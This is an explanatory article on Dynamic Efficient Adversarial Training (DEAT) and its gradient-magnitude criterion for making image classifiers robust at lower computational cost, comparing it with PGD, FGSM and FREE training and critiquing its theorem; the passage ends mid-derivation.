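# Wenjie Ruan's work on efficient adversarial training guided by gradient magnitude

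## Why adversarial training is expensive and what the authors set out to do

Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training (DEAT) is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool while using less computation than earlier methods. Fu Wang, Yanghao Zhang, Yanbin Zheng and Wenjie Ruan introduced it in March 2021, in *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*. It is a form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered to make it misclassify them. Producing those images takes up most of the computing time. DEAT reduces that time by starting with weak attacks that need little computation and strengthening them when the size of the loss gradient rises.

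### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. For images, the limit is usually a maximum change to each pixel value, written ε. Here ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use. A person barely notices a change of that size, but it can make an ordinary network fail completely. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 95.01% of the unaltered test images, but 0.00% after a 20-step attack had perturbed them.

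The usual statement of what a defence should achieve comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)}\;A_\theta(x,y),\qquad\text{where}\quad A_\theta(x,y)=\max_{-\varepsilon\le\delta\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and A is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation of the image can produce. In the inner problem, the maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss the most on a particular image. In the outer problem, the trainer chooses weights that keep the average of A across images low. If the trainer could bring that average close to zero, no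 permitted perturbation would fool the network.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that it is NP-hard and that the maximum sits inside the average, so each image needs its own perturbation. Because the weights keep changing, a perturbation that fooled the network an epoch ago may no longer do so. Training therefore requires a new approximate attack on every batch throughout the run.

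The cheapest approximation is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It takes one step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient with respect to x shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value increases the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels within the limit, this would be the best possible attack. In a deep network it is not, and projected gradient descent (PGD) allows for the curvature by taking several smaller steps of size α and measuring the gradient again before each one:

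$$\delta^{i} = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{i-1} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{i-1},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol Π stands for clipping, which brings a pixel back to the limit whenever a step carries it past. The 2021 preprint leaves the clipping out of its formula for this update but describes it in the text. PGD-k means a PGD attack with k steps.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD approximates the true maximum well. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The outer problem then becomes ordinary training on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem would justify this step if the loss were smooth and the attack found the exact maximum. Neither condition holds, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.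 On CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of size 2 under a limit of 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale), and the network had 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, well below what ordinary training gives.

### Counting the cost

Training a network alternates between a forward pass, which computes the loss on a batch of images, and a backward pass, or backpropagation, which computes the gradients. Each step of PGD needs its own forward and backward pass to find which way to change the pixels, and this takes about as much computation as the pass that updates the weights. The number of backpropagations is therefore a convenient measure of computation, and Wang and colleagues use it.

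If the training set is divided into M batches, ordinary training for T epochs (full passes through the set) takes MT backpropagations. Adversarial training with PGD-i takes (i+1)MT because each batch needs i backpropagations to build the perturbation and one to update the weights. With seven steps, that is eight times as many as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues measured a slightly smaller gap in training time on CIFAR-10, 5,418 minutes against 780, and report that adversarial training is generally 3 to 30 times slower, depending on the number of steps. Earlier groups had needed 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet, a far larger image dataset.

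One way to reduce the computation is to return to a single attack step. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that FGSM training, which most researchers had dismissed, works if the perturbation starts from a random point within the limit instead of from zero. This variant, U-FGSM, takes 2MT passes, half for the attack and half for updating the weights. In their CIFAR-10 tests, FGSM training from a zero start gave 0.00% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack. With a random start and a step of 10/255, accuracy rose to 46.06%.

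The method is fragile, though. When the same researchers raised the step size to 16/255, accuracy against PGD fell back to 0.00%. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly collapses during single-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one such collapse in a network trained with plain FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing with FGSM alone would have made the network look more robust. The loss had become sharply curved around each image, and a single straight step no longer came close to the worst perturbation. A random start delays the problem but doesn't remove it. At the step size that Wong and colleagues recommend, U-FGSM remained robust up to a perturbation limit of 9/255 and failed entirely at 10/255. Catastrophic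 overfitting is still a concern. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, includes plain FGSM training as a baseline to show how well other methods overcome it.

### Two updates from one backward pass

Shafahi and colleagues found a different way to reduce computation, which DEAT later adopted. Backpropagation works back from the loss through the layers, computing the gradient for each layer's weights. Continuing to the input pixels adds very little work, so a single backward pass can supply both the gradient for improving the weights and the gradient for changing the image to increase the loss. PGD training uses only one of these gradients from each pass and discards the other.

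Their method, FREE, uses both. It adds the current perturbation to a batch, runs one forward and one backward pass, updates the weights with one gradient and the perturbation with the other, and clips the perturbation to the limit. This alone would give each image at most one attack step per epoch, so FREE runs the procedure r times on the same batch before moving on. Each repetition is called a batch replay, and FREE-r requires rMT backpropagations. The drawback is that the attack always lags slightly, because each new perturbation comes from a gradient computed before the latest weight update.

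Wang and colleagues describe the first replay in FREE as training on clean images, with adversarial training beginning at the second. In the original algorithm, the first replay starts from the perturbation left over from the previous batch, so the images are not strictly clean. But it is at best a weak attack in practice, because that perturbation was built for other images, and Wong and colleagues see little reason to think it a good starting point for new ones.

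The formulas give the following counts for a run of ten epochs. The last column assumes CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in batches of 128, the batch size in the 2021 experiments, so M is 391.

| Method | Backpropagations per batch | Total for 10 epochs | On CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 10M | 3,910 |
| U-FGSM | 2 | 20M | 7,820 |
| FREE-4 | 4 | 40M | 15,640 |
| FREE-8 | 8 | 80M | 31,280 |
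| PGD-7 | 8 | 80M | 31,280 |

The "free" method takes as much computation as PGD-7 in this comparison because Wang and colleagues keep the number of epochs, T, at ten for every method, so the replays multiply the computation. Shafahi and colleagues instead divide the number of epochs by the number of replays, so that a whole run takes the same computation as ordinary training. Any comparison of results from the two papers has to allow for this difference.

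Timings that Wong and colleagues published suggest that the number of backpropagations tracks real training time. An epoch took 104.94 seconds with PGD-7, 25.36 seconds with U-FGSM and 13.08 seconds with FREE-8, where they counted each replay as an epoch. The three methods use eight, two and one backpropagations per epoch respectively, so each backpropagation through the data took about 13 seconds. Ten epochs of PGD-7 and ten passes through the data with FREE-8, at eight replays each, both came to about 17.5 minutes.

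FREE is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which studies whether robust models make better sources of attacks on other models, uses it for all its adversarially trained networks.

### The paper and its revisions

Fu Wang, the first author, did the work while visiting Ruan's research group, Trust AI, and Ruan is the corresponding author. According to the preprint, Fu Wang and Zheng were then at Guilin University of Electronic Technology, and Ruan and Zhang were at the University of Exeter. The preprint appeared on 4 March 2021. The paper was later a spotlight at a workshop on trustworthy embodied AI at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, under a new title, *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude*. On 14 March 2023 the group replaced the preprint with a revised version under the new title.

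The 2023 revision changed the experiments and the claims as well as the title. In 2021 the authors tested DEAT on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, while the revision's abstract reports experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The revision also introduces the name M+ acceleration for using the gradient's size to set the strength of the attack, in DEAT or in other methods. The 2021 version linked the gradient's size to a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant, a measure of how abruptly the gradient can change, but in the revision the authors wrote that it "correlates with the curvature" of the loss. The abstract on the NeurIPS page describes the strategy as "maintaining or even enhancing" robustness, while the 2023 abstract makes the more modest claim of "achieving similar robustness performance".

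### The observation behind DEAT

Wang and colleagues aimed to reach similar robustness with fewer backpropagations. To see where existing methods wasted them, they trained a mid-sized network (PreAct-ResNet 18) on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs with each method and plotted its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly under attack, after every epoch. The curve climbed in a nearly straight line with PGD-7 and U-FGSM, but not with FREE. FREE-8 gained robustness especially unsteadily, although it used twice as much computation as FREE-4.

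They attribute this to too many replays, arguing that a network trained too many times in a row on one batch begins to forget what it learned from the others. This is called catastrophic forgetting, which is different from catastrophic overfitting. Shafahi and colleagues had already raised this possibility. They imagined an extreme case in which all the informative images of one class fall in the first few batches, so the network sees nothing useful about that class for the rest of the epoch. When they replayed batches in ordinary training, without any attack, a few replays did little harm to accuracy, but many replays reduced it severely.

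The diagnosis is plausible, but an unsteady curve is indirect evidence for it. Wang and colleagues did not measure forgetting itself, for instance by checking whether accuracy on earlier batches fell as the replays went on. In the older, longer runs of Shafahi and colleagues, which held the total number of updates constant, eight replays also did better than four. FREE-8 reached 46.82% against a 20-step attack and FREE-4 only 41.15%, while going from eight replays to ten brought no further gain. So eight replays are not too many in general, though they may well be too many in a short run, or early in one. In its code release, the group claims more than this evidence supports, stating without qualification that "redundant adversarial iteration would hurt the trained models' robustness".

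Earlier work also supported saving computation in the early epochs. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Yisen Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured how close each attack came to solving the inner problem. They found that attacks that solve it well matter late in training but are unnecessary early on, when they may even make the network less robust. They therefore made the attacks more exact as training proceeded, so the idea of gradually strengthening the attack predates DEAT.

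Ruan and his co-authors applied it to batch replays. If r varies between epochs, the total number of backpropagations is M times the sum of r over all epochs. Running an epoch with one replay instead of eight therefore saves 7M backpropagations, which is useful only if the network ends up about as robust as it would have been otherwise.

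## How the training procedure decides when to strengthen the attack

DEAT works much like FREE, except that r, the number of batch replays, starts at one and can rise by one at the end of an epoch. Wang and colleagues first tried two rules for when to raise r, both of which depend on a number chosen in advance. They then replaced these with a rule based on the gradient, which they also applied to other forms of adversarial training.

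### The DEAT loop

For each batch of images, DEAT starts from a new random perturbation δ, whereas FREE reuses the one from the previous batch. Like FREE, DEAT then runs r replays. Each replay uses one backward pass to update first the weights and then the perturbation, which moves by the step size α at every pixel and is then clipped. After the last batch of the epoch, DEAT adds one to r if its criterion holds.

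DEAT updates the weights before the perturbation, so an attack step affects only the next replay. When r is 1, there is no next replay, and the network trains on images with only random noise added. Wang and colleagues count this as training on natural images. When r is 2, the second replay uses images that have gone through one attack step. This is close to U-FGSM and takes the same computation, but DEAT updates the weights on both passes, while U-FGSM updates them only on the second.

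Adding a replay gives the final perturbation one more attack step and the network one more weight update from the same batch. So if the network becomes more robust after an increase, the stronger attack may not be the only reason. The extra updates also bring back the repetition late in training that the authors blame for FREE-8's unsteady progress.

In the experiments, the attack's step size α is 10/255 and the limit is 8/255, so a pixel that starts at zero overshoots the limit in one step and is clipped back to it. A pixel that starts at −8/255 and moves upwards reaches only +2/255. If the starting values are spread evenly over the permitted range, five in eight pixels are at the limit after the first step. A second step in the same direction takes the rest there.

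### Two criteria set by hand

The simplest criterion is the calendar. DEAT-3 adds a replay every three epochs, whatever the state of the network. Over ten epochs the numbers of replays are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, which add up to 22. The run therefore takes 22M backpropagations, where M is the number of batches, against 40M for FREE-4. For T epochs and an increase every d epochs, the general formula is

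$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{T(T+d)}{2d}\,M$$

which is exact when T is a multiple of d and here gives 21.7M.

The 22M figure comes from the ten-epoch run that Wang and colleagues used to illustrate the idea. In their main comparison, they trained DEAT-3 for twelve epochs, because its early epochs involve no attack, and FREE-4 for ten. The two extra epochs have four replays each, which brings DEAT-3's total to 30M and reduces its saving over FREE-4 from 45% to 25%.

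The formula also shows that DEAT-3 suits only short runs, since its total computation grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs. In a run of 50 epochs, r would reach 17 and the total would be 442M, more than FREE-8's 400M. A longer run would need a larger d, which the user would have to choose.

DEAT-40% instead adds a replay after any epoch in which training accuracy exceeds 40%. Wang and colleagues had noticed that accuracy during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 rose only slightly above this figure, and they took reaching it as a sign that the network had learned to handle the current attack. The added replay strengthens the attack and lowers the accuracy, so r then stays the same until accuracy exceeds 40% again. The total amount of computation depends on how quickly that happens, and in the ten-epoch illustration it was 25M.

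The 40% threshold is specific to one dataset. Accuracy is lower throughout training on the harder CIFAR-100, so a network might pass 40% while it trains on nearly clean images and then stay below 40% once the attack begins, which would leave r stuck at 2. The group therefore lowered the threshold to 20% by hand for CIFAR-100. Choosing this value required some idea of how adversarial training on that dataset usually goes, and a method meant to save computation should not depend on a trial run.

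### The gradient criterion

M-DEAT keeps the same training loop but takes its threshold from the run itself. During each epoch it adds up the gradient magnitude:

$$l_X = \sum_{x\in X}\big\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\big\rVert_1$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of the gradient over all the pixels of an image, and X is the training set. Wang and colleagues take a rising l_X as a sign that the attack no longer brings the images close to the worst permitted perturbation. The attack already computes the pixel gradients, so the only extra work is summing their absolute values and making one comparison per epoch.

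If a batch has several replays, l_X includes only the gradient from the last one. The weights change from batch to batch, so l_X sums gradients from many slightly different versions of the network over the epoch and does not measure the finished network.

After epoch 1, the procedure always raises r to 2. After epoch 2, the first with real adversarial examples, it leaves r unchanged and sets a threshold of γ·l_X, where γ is a constant close to 1. After each later epoch, it compares l_X with the threshold. If l_X is larger, it raises r by one and resets the threshold to γ times the current l_X.

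The following six epochs use invented values of l_X, with γ at 1.01.

| Epoch | Replays | l_X (invented) | Threshold at the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 900 | none | r rises to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 500 | none | threshold set to 505 |
| 3 | 2 | 503 | 505 | no change |
| 4 | 2 | 520 | 505 | r rises to 3, threshold to 525.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 480 | 525.2 | no change |
| 6 | 3 | 530 | 525.2 | r rises to 4, threshold to 535.3 |

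These six epochs take 13M backpropagations, compared with 24M for six epochs of FREE-4. γ keeps small rises in the gradient from adding a replay. With γ at exactly 1, the threshold in epoch 3 would have been 500, and a rise of less than one percent would have added a replay. The threshold leaves out epoch 1 because the gradient is large while the network is still untrained. A threshold based on epoch 1's value of 900 would have kept r at 2 for all six epochs.

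When γ is 1, the rule amounts to adding a replay each time l_X sets a new record, counting from epoch 2. The stated aim is to keep the gradient magnitude within a small interval, but the rule does this only loosely. Each increase also raises the threshold, so the gradient magnitude can drift upwards through a series of records and never return to its level in epoch 2. Because r never falls, one unusually high epoch adds a replay to every later epoch, even if l_X drops straight back.

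Because r rises by at most one per epoch, the total computation is bounded. In the group's eleven-epoch M-DEAT runs, it must lie between 21M, if the gradient never crosses the threshold, and 57M, if it crosses every time. FREE-4 takes 40M in its ten epochs, so the rule doesn't guarantee a saving, and nobody can know the exact total before the run.

Ruan and colleagues call M-DEAT "fully automatic", which is a little too strong. In the short runs, they set γ to 1 for PreAct-ResNet 18 and to 1.01 for the larger Wide-ResNet 34. They used 1.01 for all the longer runs. They also chose the step size by hand, and a step of 14/255 led to many more backpropagations for slightly better robustness. Still, choosing γ requires far less knowledge of the task than choosing a 40% accuracy threshold, because γ sets a permitted relative increase from a level that the network and dataset determine.

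### M+ acceleration in other methods

The same rule can control the number of attack steps in methods that have no batch replays. This is the M+ acceleration of the 2023 revision, which Wang and colleagues describe as compatible with most existing adversarial training techniques. M+PGD starts with one attack step per batch, increases to two after the first epoch, and adds more whenever l_X crosses the threshold. It updates the weights only once per batch, after the attack. Increasing r therefore strengthens the attack without adding a weight update, so M+PGD is a cleaner test of the schedule than M-DEAT.

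The step size has to change along with the number of steps, r. Ordinary PGD training can use small steps because it takes many of them, but a single small step would not reach the perturbation limit, ε. The group therefore adjusts the step size each epoch so that r steps together can cover at least ε. If ε is 8/255, a single step must be at least 8/255 long, while four steps can each be as short as 2/255. The 2021 paper gives this condition but no formula for the adjustment.

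Wang and colleagues also cap M+PGD at the number of steps in the PGD training it replaces. Once r reaches the cap, the two methods do the same amount of work, so all the savings come from the early epochs. With a cap of seven, an epoch with r steps costs (r+1)M backpropagations instead of 8M. The fastest possible rise takes r through 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 before it reaches seven in epoch 8, and this saves 26M. In a run of 50 epochs, which takes 400M with PGD-7, the guaranteed saving is thus 6.5%, and anything beyond that depends on the gradient staying below its threshold for a while. (The printed pseudocode runs the attack for the full number of steps in every epoch, which would save nothing. The text makes clear that r is meant.)

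M+TRADES and M+MART follow the same procedure with different loss functions. TRADES takes the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed versions of an image. MART trains on the perturbed images and adds a similar penalty, with more weight on images that the network tends to misclassify even when they are clean. Both originally use ten attack steps per batch, so a schedule that starts at one step can save more computation with them than with PGD-7.

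### Using the gradient to stop training

U-FGSM takes a single attack step throughout, so there is no number of steps to raise. Here the group uses l_X to decide when to end the run, because they saw it surge as soon as catastrophic overfitting set in. They compute the average change per epoch over the last m epochs:

$$R^t = \frac{l_X^t - l_X^{t-m}}{m}$$

Training stops when R^t is greater than γR^{t−1}, that is, when the gradient magnitude is growing much faster than it was one epoch earlier. Here m is 2 and γ is 1.5, a much looser setting than in M-DEAT. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that l_X is 400, 404, 410, 414 and 500 in five successive epochs. R is 5 after the third and fourth epochs and 45 after the fifth. Since 45 exceeds 1.5 times 5, training stops.

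Wong and colleagues had dealt with catastrophic overfitting by setting aside a batch of training images, regularly attacking it with five-step PGD, and stopping training when accuracy on it collapsed. The gradient rule avoids this extra attack, but it is a less direct check because the PGD test measures the robustness that catastrophic overfitting destroys.

As written, the formula also works only while the gradient is growing. If l_X fell steadily by 10 per epoch, R would be −10 each time and γR would be −15. Since −10 is greater than −15, the rule would stop a run in which nothing had gone wrong. The group's reported runs lasted 15 to 20 epochs on average, so the flaw did not stop them at the start, but anyone who reuses the rule could avoid it by also requiring R to be positive.

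### Earlier ways to vary the attack

Curriculum Adversarial Training, introduced by Cai and colleagues in 2018, had already increased the number of PGD steps during training. Yisen Wang's group criticized this approach in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, arguing that more steps do not reliably make the attack stronger. Extra steps can overshoot the maximum, and after the same number of steps some images are close to their worst perturbation while others are far from it. The objection also applies to DEAT, since r is a number of steps and is the same for every image. M-DEAT's steps of 10/255 make overshooting easy. If the gradient changes sign at a pixel that has reached +8, the next step takes it to −2, so it cannot settle near the limit.

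Yisen Wang's group controlled the quality of the attack directly. Their Dynamic Adversarial Training applies their measure of attack quality to each image, with zero as a perfect score, and stops attacking an image once its score falls below a target. The target c for epoch t follows a fixed line:

$$c_t = \max\!\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\;0\right)$$

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, c_max is 0.5, T′ is 100 and training lasts 120 epochs. The target falls to 0.25 at epoch 50 and to zero at epoch 100, and from then on nearly every image gets the full ten steps. The method adapts the attack to each image but lowers the target on a fixed schedule, and DEAT-3 also uses a fixed schedule for its replays. M-DEAT treats all images the same and uses the gradient magnitude during training to decide when to strengthen the attack.

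Yisen Wang's group also had a different aim: they wanted more robust networks and did not design their procedure for speed. It keeps passing the whole batch through the network until every image has met the target or the ten steps are used up, so one difficult image can require as much computation as a whole batch of them. In M-DEAT, an epoch with two replays takes exactly 2M backpropagations.

Friendly Adversarial Training (FAT), which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, also decides image by image, but with a simpler test. It runs PGD until the network misclassifies the image, then allows a set number of further steps, written τ, before stopping. An untrained network misclassifies most images right away, so the attacks start short and grow longer as the network improves, without any threshold or schedule. Wang and colleagues ran FAT with τ at 3 and a maximum of five steps, so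 the number of steps varied only from three, for an image the network gets wrong from the start, to five, for one it never gets wrong.

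## What the size of the gradient does and does not reveal

M-DEAT strengthens the attack when the gradient magnitude, l_X, rises past its threshold. This makes sense only if a rise means the current attack has become too weak. In 2021, Wang and colleagues supported that interpretation with a theorem and, more convincingly, with measurements from training runs.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem treats the loss as a function of the image alone, written f, with fixed weights. Its first assumption is that the gradient of f changes at a bounded rate:

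$$\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(\hat x)\rVert_1\;\le\; l_{xx}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_\infty$$

The left side is the change in the gradient between two images, added up over all pixels. On the right, the double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest change to any single pixel. The Lipschitz constant l_xx limits how sharply the loss surface can bend. If it is zero, the gradient is the same everywhere and the loss is linear. The second assumption is that f has a stationary point x*, where the gradient is zero.

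For any adversarial example x′ within the perturbation limit, the theorem then states that

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla f(x')\rVert_1}{2\varepsilon\,|x|}\;\le\; l_{xx}$$

where |x| is the number of values in the image. The proof applies the first assumption to x′ and x*. Because the gradient at x* is zero, the left side reduces to the gradient magnitude at x′, which can therefore be no larger than l_xx times the distance from x′ to x*. That distance is at most the distance from x′ to the original image x plus the distance from x to x*. Wang and colleagues bound each of these by ε|x|, and dividing by the total gives the result. Put simply, if the slope is steep in one place and zero close by, it must change quickly in between.

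The inequality implies that l_xx is large when the gradient is large, but it does not limit l_xx when the gradient is small. At the top of a peak, for example, the gradient is zero however sharp the peak is. Wang and colleagues want to keep the gradient magnitude small partly because earlier work had linked a flat loss surface to successful adversarial training, but their theorem cannot show that a surface is flat. At most, a small l_X means that one sign of bending is absent.

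### Gaps in the proof

The factor |x| in the proof looks wrong. The proof measures distance by the largest change to a single pixel, which is never more than ε between x and x′. The factor would belong there only if the distance were a sum over all the pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, |x| is 3,072. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε is 8/255 and the gradient magnitude for an image is 1, the lower bound on l_xx is 15.9 without the factor and about 0.005 with it. M-DEAT is unaffected because it compares l_X only with earlier values of l_X, so any constant factor cancels out.

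A more serious problem is that the proof needs the stationary point x* to lie within the perturbation limit, so that its distance from x is at most ε, but the stated assumption is only that x* exists. Suppose an image has a single pixel, on the 0 to 255 scale, and the limit is 8. The slope of the loss is 40 at the original value and falls by 1 with each unit the pixel moves up, so the stationary point is 40 units away. The worst permitted perturbation is +8, where the slope is still 32. The theorem would put l_xx at 32/16 = 2 or more, but the slope changes at a rate of only 1.

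The oversized factor hides this problem for real images. On the 0 to 1 scale, ε|x| is about 96 for CIFAR-10, while two images can differ by at most 1 at any pixel, so the printed inequality holds even if x* is a completely different image. But the bound is then very weak, and it concerns bending anywhere between x′ and that other image, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted an estimate for the neighbourhood of one training example.

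To support the assumption, they cite a proof by Zhun Deng and colleagues that a gradient-based attack can find a local maximum. But a maximum under a limit need not be a stationary point, and often lies on the edge, where the loss would keep rising if the attack could go further. A linear loss is the extreme case, because its gradient can be arbitrarily large while l_xx is zero and no stationary point exists. Single-step training works best when the loss is close to linear within the limit, so the assumption is least likely to hold for the networks that such training is supposed to produce.

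The smoothness assumption is also questionable. PreAct-ResNet 18 uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so no finite l_xx can bound how fast it changes. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* relies on a similar assumption and defends it by citing research on very large networks, whose loss is "semi-smooth". That defence is reasonable, and this assumption probably does less harm than the other one.

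The gradient magnitude measures how steeply the loss can rise around x′. Multiplied by ε, it gives the largest increase that a further perturbation of size ε could cause if the loss were linear there. This interpretation does not require a stationary point. But the gradient magnitude does not measure curvature, since a steep surface can be straight.

### A measure that allows for the edge

Two years before DEAT, Yisen Wang's group had warned that the size of the gradient is the wrong test for a maximization with limits. In its place they proposed a measure based on an idea from constrained optimization, the Frank–Wolfe gap. It is the most that the attack could still gain by moving from x′ to any other permitted image, if the loss were a straight-line function from there on. For a limit on each pixel it works out as

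$$c(x')=\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla f(x')\rVert_1-\langle x'-x,\;\nabla f(x')\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the perturbation and the gradient pixel by pixel and adding the products. The first term is the gain available from the original image, and the second is the part of that gain already achieved by the perturbation. Each pixel therefore contributes the size of its gradient times the distance it can still move in the direction that increases the loss. A perfect score of zero is possible inside the allowed region if the gradient is zero, and also at the edge if every pixel with a nonzero gradient has already moved as far as allowed in that direction.

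Two pixels are enough to show the difference. Suppose the limit is 8 and the gradient at x′ is (0.3, −0.1), so raising the first pixel or lowering the second increases the loss.

| Perturbation | Gradient magnitude | c |
|---|---|---|
| (8, −8) | 0.4 | 0 |
| (8, 2) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| (−8, 8) | 0.4 | 6.4 |

The gradient magnitude is the same for the first attack, which cannot improve any further, and the last, which has moved both pixels in the wrong direction.

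Still, c is never larger than 2ε times the gradient magnitude, because no pixel can be more than 2ε from where it should be. If l_X is small, the attacks as a whole must therefore be close to a solution by this measure, but when it is large they may be anything from poor to perfect. M-DEAT responds to increases in l_X, even though the inequality does not show that a larger l_X means worse attacks. It could have used c instead with almost no extra computation, because each replay already has both the perturbation and the gradient in memory, but the 2021 experiments do not compare c with l_X.

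Experiments also support c as a measure. Yisen Wang's group attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with PGD-10 and sorted the results into 20 bins by their value of c. As c approached zero, the network's accuracy fell steadily and its loss rose. The group then trained a larger network in three ways. Its accuracy against a 20-step attack was 45.8% with the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, 46.06% when the number of attack steps in training increased on a schedule, and 48.70% when training controlled c instead. Against C&W, an attack that maximizes the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one, the step schedule reached 42.28%, below the 46.8% of standard adversarial training, while controlling c reached 47.27%. These results support the group's objection to controlling an attack by its number of steps, which M-DEAT also does.

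### How the gradient magnitude behaves during training

Wang and colleagues recorded l_X while training PreAct-ResNet 18 on CIFAR-10 with four methods. With M-DEAT and U-FGSM, it was high in the first epoch, dropped, and then stayed roughly level. With FREE and PGD-7, it rose as the network grew more robust. They took the rise as a sign that the quality of the training examples was declining, since a small gradient would mean that the attack was close to a local maximum. (In one passage they write "local minimum", presumably by mistake, though the gradient is zero at a minimum too.) They concluded that efficient adversarial training depends on keeping the quality of the examples at a certain level.

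The older measure somewhat supports this reading. When Yisen Wang's group trained with a fixed PGD attack, c was markedly lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so reaching a maximum did become harder as training went on. Using FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved both the final robustness and the convergence of the later attacks. But c grows in proportion to the gradient if nothing else changes, so part of its increase may reflect a steeper loss.

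Wang and colleagues' explanation of the curves is less convincing. They say that quality declines in FREE and PGD because these methods use the same attack in every epoch, but U-FGSM does too, and its l_X stays level. M-DEAT's rule aims to keep l_X level, so its level curve is not independent evidence that a level curve is useful. In the short runs, FREE also ended up about as robust as M-DEAT, even though its l_X rose. The remaining possible benefit is efficiency, but M-DEAT needs less computation because it does fewer replays, whether or not l_X is related to quality.

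The methods also measure the gradient at different points. In M-DEAT and PGD, l_X comes from the last gradient the attack computes, just before its final step. In a seven-step attack, the attack has already changed the image six times by then. U-FGSM takes a single step, so its only gradient comes from an image with only random noise added. The printed pseudocode for U-FGSM leaves out the line that adds up l_X, but if the group computed it the same way, the U-FGSM curve describes noisy images rather than adversarial examples.

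The evidence on whether l_X can instead measure robustness is mixed. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports much smaller gradients in adversarially trained networks than in undefended ones, and proposes that small gradients are directly linked to robustness. In the 2021 curves for FREE and PGD, however, the gradient grows along with robustness. Both findings can be true because the 2018 paper compares finished networks on unaltered test images, while l_X is measured on attacked images as one network trains. A network's gradients may grow during adversarial training and still stay far below those of an undefended network. The drop in l_X after M-DEAT's first epoch fits the 2018 result, since that epoch is close to ordinary training, but this does not explain why l_X also begins high for U-FGSM, which trains on attacked images from the start.

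*Bilateral Adversarial Training* also reports that gradients are much larger on images the network misclassifies than on those it classifies correctly, which complicates using l_X to judge the quality of adversarial examples. A stronger attack causes more errors, so it may raise l_X, whereas Wang and colleagues expect better examples to lower it. A change in l_X combines these effects. If l_X rises for a harmless reason, M-DEAT adds a replay and wastes some computation. The more serious error occurs when l_X stays flat while the attack weakens, because the network loses robustness and nothing in the procedure corrects it.

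The size of the gradient is most clearly informative during catastrophic overfitting. Wang and colleagues provoked this by training with U-FGSM at a step size of 12/255 and a constant learning rate for 30 epochs. At epoch 23, accuracy against PGD collapsed and l_X rose sharply. The theorem's intuition is sound here, because earlier work had found that the loss bends sharply during such a collapse. A surge this large is easy to recognize without knowing what ordinary fluctuations in l_X mean, and it is a good reason to stop a run. But it is little help in deciding whether a rise of one percent should trigger another replay.

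### From a Lipschitz bound to curvature

The 2023 revision replaced the Lipschitz bound with a correlation with curvature, which had already appeared in the 2022 workshop abstract. Wang and colleagues still describe a connection with the "local Lipschitz constant" on the code page, although the page has the new title.

The new wording is easier to defend because a correlation can hold in practice even if a linear loss is a counterexample in principle. But a correlation is an empirical claim, and the 2021 experiments track l_X without measuring curvature separately.

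A simple model suggests when the correlation should hold. Take a network with two classes that gives probability q to the correct one, and consider a region in which no ReLU unit switches, so that the gap between the two class scores is linear in the pixels. Let s be the gradient magnitude of that gap. With the usual cross-entropy loss,

$$\lVert\nabla f\rVert_1=(1-q)\,s,\qquad l_{xx}=q(1-q)\,s^2$$

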